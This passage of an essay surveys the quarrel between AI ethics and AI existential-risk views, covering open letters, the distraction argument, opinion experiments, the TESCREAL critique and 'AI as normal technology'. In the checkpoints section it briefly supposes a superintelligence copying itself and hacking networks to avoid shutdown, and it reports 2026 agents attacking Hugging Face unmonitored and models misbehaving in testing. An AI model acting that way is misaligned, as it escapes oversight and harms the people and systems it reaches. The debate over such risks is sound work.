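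Two open letters made the dispute public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the reaction to the first letter. Other researchers, who also wanted to reduce the harm AI does, complained that the signatories had focused too much on speculative dangers and ignored the harm the industry was already doing to people.

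In June *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people judge risks in public, quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Meredith Whittaker, a prominent AI ethicist, called the danger a "ghost story".

Häggström expected to find AI ethicists and AI safety researchers telling each other to be quiet, but he found that nearly all such calls came from the ethicists. He works mainly on the safety side, and Bristow and colleagues record grievances that his count leaves out. Ethicists complain that safety researchers have dismissed their concerns as "pet issues", and that companies that now say they care about safety once punished staff for raising present harms. Contempt seems to have run both ways, even if the demands for silence came mostly from one side.

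### Whether attention is a fixed sum

Critics have mostly made their case in newspapers, interviews and blogs. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) therefore rebuilt three common arguments, including the distraction argument, as premises and conclusions so that they could test each part.

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, lets companies frame those debates around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
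2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. It therefore distracts from that harm.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy did so by playing down risks. In 2024, California's governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the argument lacks empirical support, though they accept that some trade-offs between the two kinds of risk may exist.

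The veto is now a weaker example, because a year later California enacted SB 53, which is about catastrophic risk. At least one legislature now passes laws on dangers that critics call speculative. That doesn't show that SB 53 displaced anything, but the argument needs more recent evidence than a 2024 veto. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March letter, though readers who distrust the institute can still check the paper's reasoning.

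The critics' own version is more careful than the reconstruction. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object to making extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they don't want research on it to stop. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and people take cues from one another about what to notice. Rules written with superintelligence in mind may also suit present problems badly. For example, a ban on releasing models openly might hinder a runaway AI system, but it could protect monopolies and make AI harder for outsiders to inspect.

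Richards and colleagues then claim that putting existential risk first may impair work on known harms, but that putting known harms first doesn't impair work on existential risk. Limited attention can't establish this asymmetry, because a legislature that spends an afternoon on hiring software can't spend the same afternoon on runaway AI. The asymmetry also requires that work on present harms help to prevent extinction. Richards and colleagues do claim this, and it's plausible for manipulation and fraud, which a hostile AI system might use too. It's less plausible for a system that resists correction, since engineers would learn little about that problem from better rules on hiring software.

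Häggström points out that attention needn't be a fixed sum at all. Let T be everything that society spends on the effects of AI, in money or attention, and let s be the share that goes to existential risk. What remains for present harms is

T × (1 − s).

As an invented example, suppose the total, T, is 100 and the share going to extinction risk, s, is 20 per cent, which leaves 80 for present harms. If warnings about extinction raise T to 150 and s to 40 per cent, present harms get 90, a smaller share of a larger total. If T rises only to 120, they get 72. With s at 40 per cent, T has to grow by a third for present harms to get as much as they did before the warnings.

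So both sides could be right, since AI ethics could get a smaller share of attention and resources but a larger amount of them. Häggström cites a review of several indicators for 2023, which suggests that AI ethics gained attention and resources after the open letters. But the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the whole subject famous at about the same time, and nobody can cleanly separate their effect from the effect of the warnings.

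### Five headlines and 10,800 people

The best direct test of the distraction claim measures individual opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

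Participants in the main groups saw five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, all about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could cause. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

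The table shows the average effect of the existential headlines on these ratings. An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capacity to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
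| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, but there is no consistent sign that they reduced worry about present harm. In the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen.

One result, from the second study, supports the critics. People who read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so it would be wrong to dismiss the result. But the third study, which was larger and aimed to replicate the earlier ones, found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily be chance.

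These experiments can't settle how existential warnings affect funding or law. A participant can rate every harm a ten, but a foundation with $10 million to spend has to choose among them. Five headlines are also a weak substitute for years of news coverage, and people on a survey website don't award grants or schedule committee hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether the warnings divert funding, expertise and regulatory attention. A test of institutions would need records of grants, hearings and staff from before and after the warnings, and a comparable funder or country that the warnings hardly reached.

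Other opinion research points the same way. Häggström describes an earlier experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first encountered safety concerns gave more support to tackling ethical problems. However, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for getting them to act, while jobs and children were the strongest. If that result holds up, campaigners who lead with extinction may lose support for regulation of any kind. That is a different harm from the one critics usually allege, and it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

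### Who gains from the warning

A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful. Bristow and colleagues list what the company can gain: publicity, recruits, investors, influence over regulators, and perhaps complicated rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. Fewer people ask about copyright, surveillance or pay. News organisations gain readers. An academic who sincerely warns of extinction may unintentionally contribute to all of this.

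Swoboda and colleagues reply that this would be a risky strategy, since frightened voters tend to want more regulation. People who dismiss the existential threat can also have commercial interests, so such interests can't refute one side without refuting the other. Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he dismissed speculative predictions about AI, and a Google vice president co-wrote the *Noema* essay.

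Whether safety rules keep rivals out, as critics charge, depends on the rule. SB 53 requires safety frameworks only from the largest developers, so it does little to burden start-ups. Requiring a licence for every new model could well shut rivals out.

Motive matters when the only evidence is someone's word. Suppose a company would issue a warning 80 per cent of the time whether or not the danger was real. Its warning then carries no information, so a listener should neither raise nor lower her estimate, although people who distrust a company often lower theirs. Now suppose a speaker loses something by speaking, and is three times as likely to speak if the danger is real. A listener who began at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19, should move to odds of 3 to 19, about 14 per cent. The warnings of September 2026 came from both sorts of speaker, a chief executive and a researcher who had given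 up his job. Arguments and test results are different because anyone can examine them without trusting the person who offers them.

### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the idea's origins. In "The TESCREAL Bundle", they argue that the values behind much of the drive to build general AI descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Their acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements concerned with improving humanity through technology or with the very long future. They argue that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes survive in the push to build general AI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power while their builders use the language of "safety" to escape accountability.

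This thesis is mainly about why people build general AI, but it also raises a fair question about the warnings. If existential risk means losing humanity's potential, a narrow group may define that potential to suit themselves. Häggström thinks the thesis is unfair, but he concedes that the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement and then kept racing. He accuses Gebru and Torres of "grievance archaeology" and of cutting short a remark by Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had called superhuman AI a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, and they left out his next words, that those harms were happening now and needed urgent attention.

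Even a correct genealogy wouldn't show that the danger is unreal. Samuel Butler and Alan Turing worried about machines taking control long before effective altruism or longtermism existed, and eugenics appears nowhere in the premises about goals and power. Bristow and colleagues suggest using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a broad concept and the particular conceptions people form of it. Someone can accept the concept of AI safety but reject a conception in which building superintelligence is humanity's destiny.

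The existential claim's longtermist ancestry matters more to how much moral weight future lives get than to how likely a catastrophe is. A person who distrusts longtermism can ignore future lives and still fear for the people alive now. Häggström has stopped stressing future generations in public because he thinks the chance that AI will kill his listeners is reason enough for concern. The remedy that Gebru and Torres propose would also largely satisfy someone who fears a misaligned superintelligence. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, with safety protocols to match, instead of a machine that can supposedly do everything.

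Defenders of the existential claim also make the mistake of judging a view by its origins. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to the claim's best-known critics, attributes the popularity of their essay mainly to people wanting it to be true. Perhaps people do want that, but it doesn't make the essay's forecast wrong.

### People already harmed

The most serious complaint about how the existential framing is used concerns justice. The people suffering from AI now are seldom the ones who write about extinction. TIME describes Gebru's work on the poorly paid and insecure workers, many in poorer countries, on whom the AI industry depends. She says that picturing a sentient machine helps to hide them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the complaint to whole regions, arguing that wealthy parties in the global North seek to minimise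 future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models.

They don't want people to dismiss existential risk entirely, and they think the usual Western list of immediate harms also misses much of what happens in poorer countries. So replacing talk of extinction with talk of deepfakes would not satisfy them.

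Concern for data workers in Nairobi is no reason to ignore extinction, which would kill them too. But the complaint is about who sets the priorities and who bears the burdens, and it holds even if the danger is real. A worker with an unpaid claim against an AI company still has that claim whatever the probability of extinction. A government that funds safety research and neglects her has wronged her, even if the research is excellent. The proper response is to pay her and give people like her a say.

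### Human frailty and checkpoints

The other two arguments that Swoboda and colleagues examine are about whether existential risk needs special attention. The argument from human frailty starts from the claim that AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, ignorant or malicious. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the danger, and since there are plenty of other reasons to reduce them, there is little need to give superintelligence scenarios much attention.

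Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the first claim covers every case, because separate groups of researchers might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is a human failing too, but if every possible disaster counts as human frailty, the advice to reduce frailty is too vague to act on. Working out which failings matter would require studying the scenarios that the argument sets aside. People may also get only one chance to handle a superintelligence safely, unlike most technologies. The argument supports better training, regulation and testing, but it does not justify doing nothing else.

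The checkpoints argument comes largely from the *Noema* essay. Before AI could exterminate anyone, people would have to build a superintelligence, automate the whole economy or hand over weapons of mass destruction. They could stop at each point, and could still shut the AI down afterwards. Richards and colleagues add that an AI system that depends on people for power and chips would have reason to preserve people, as people have reason to preserve the plants that make oxygen.

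Swoboda and colleagues think that relying on the later checkpoints means underestimating a superintelligence, which could make money on financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They are more hopeful about the decision whether to build one. But developers might not recognise a dangerous system in time, and rivals might not agree to stop. No laboratory joined the pause requested in the March 2023 letter.

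Their reply to the later checkpoints is too quick, because money and stolen passwords don't replace the people who run the power stations an AI system needs.

The events of 2026 are mixed evidence about the earlier checkpoints. OpenAI paused work on Astra when the model seemed close to a threshold, so a company can stop, at least briefly and on its own judgement. But hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer while nobody was monitoring them. Richards and colleagues expect people to know in advance when the risk is becoming credible, which requires someone to be monitoring the systems.

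### A common opponent, and more than two camps

Häggström thinks AI ethicists and safety researchers are fighting the wrong people. He identifies a third camp, the accelerationists, who mainly fear that excessive caution will delay or prevent AI's benefits. They include the investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Any two of the three camps can be paired against the third. LeCun joined the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell in a public debate in June 2023 to argue against existential risk. Torres pairs safety researchers with accelerationists, expecting the safety researchers to join the race once they think alignment is solved. Häggström prefers to pair ethics with safety because both want companies to proceed carefully, which companies can't do while they don't know how to control their own systems.

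Bristow and colleagues go further and deny that there are two camps to reconcile. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether open models are dangerous, how far anyone can steer technology, and much else, and their answers don't divide them neatly into two groups. The usual labels are also misleading, because "long-term" risks may arrive within a decade, "near-term" ones such as discrimination will last, and a wrongful arrest is a safety issue for the person arrested. Bristow and colleagues do identify one root disagreement, about how likely AI is to escape control. They advise testing disputed claims where possible and acknowledging publicly when the other side is right.

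This is a better description of the people involved, and it fits the convergence that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured between the two fields. Both groups can support incident reports, outside audits and whistleblower protection. But an alliance may be hard to maintain, because they may disagree about whether companies should release powerful models openly.

### AI as normal technology

That conflict is central to the existential framing's main rival. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Although they call AI "normal", they expect it to transform economies over decades. They also think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

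They first argue that AI will spread slowly. New methods may arrive quickly, but turning them into useful products takes longer, and organisations change more slowly still. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. While AI spreads at this pace, more and more human work will consist of supervising it. Companies will also require a system to work reliably on small tasks before they trust it with large ones. If a robot robbed a shop because someone had told it to fetch paperclips quickly, it would be switched off long before anyone let it run a factory.

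Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry most about inequality, surveillance, a weakened press and concentrated power, which they consider extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

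The asteroid comparison also helps their opponents. Nobody thought the asteroid too speculative to track. Measuring its path did not bring it closer, whereas some of the most informative observations about AI come from building more capable systems. Events in the summer of 2026 also tested their account of how organisations grant trust. The models misbehaved during testing, as the account predicts, and people cut them off. But the tests reached real companies, so the supposedly low-stakes stage was less contained than the argument requires.

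The two framings lead to different policies. Someone who fears superintelligence may favour nonproliferation, keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor think this concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover, through secure software, early warnings, a free press and many competing developers. They admit that wide access to AI could make a superintelligence, if one ever emerged, harder to control.

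Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026, after the journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view of jobs but not of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal at all. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor separate two arguments that readers had treated as one. Slow adoption protects jobs, but it doesn't protect against criminals, because they can use AI in an attack without first reorganising a company. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They expect a rough transition for hospitals, schools and power grids, and they concede that governments have so far done little to build resilience. In their view, restricting leading models would gain only a few months, because freely available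 models are that close behind.

In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor also list an August 2026 essay that uses two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Such findings go out of date quickly. A month later, Amodei said that AI had sped up the building of its own successors.

Resilience is no help after an existential catastrophe, but it can make one less likely. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, the existential risk that arises through a catastrophe is P(C) × (1 − Q), where P(C) is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of coming through it. Nonproliferation aims mainly to lower P(C), while resilience can also raise Q. With the invented figures used earlier, 10 per cent for P(C) and 95 per cent for Q, the risk is 0.5 per cent. Halving P(C) cuts the risk to 0.25 per cent, while raising Q to 98 per cent cuts it to 0.2 per cent. A government could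 pursue both policies, except where one undoes the other, as with open models.
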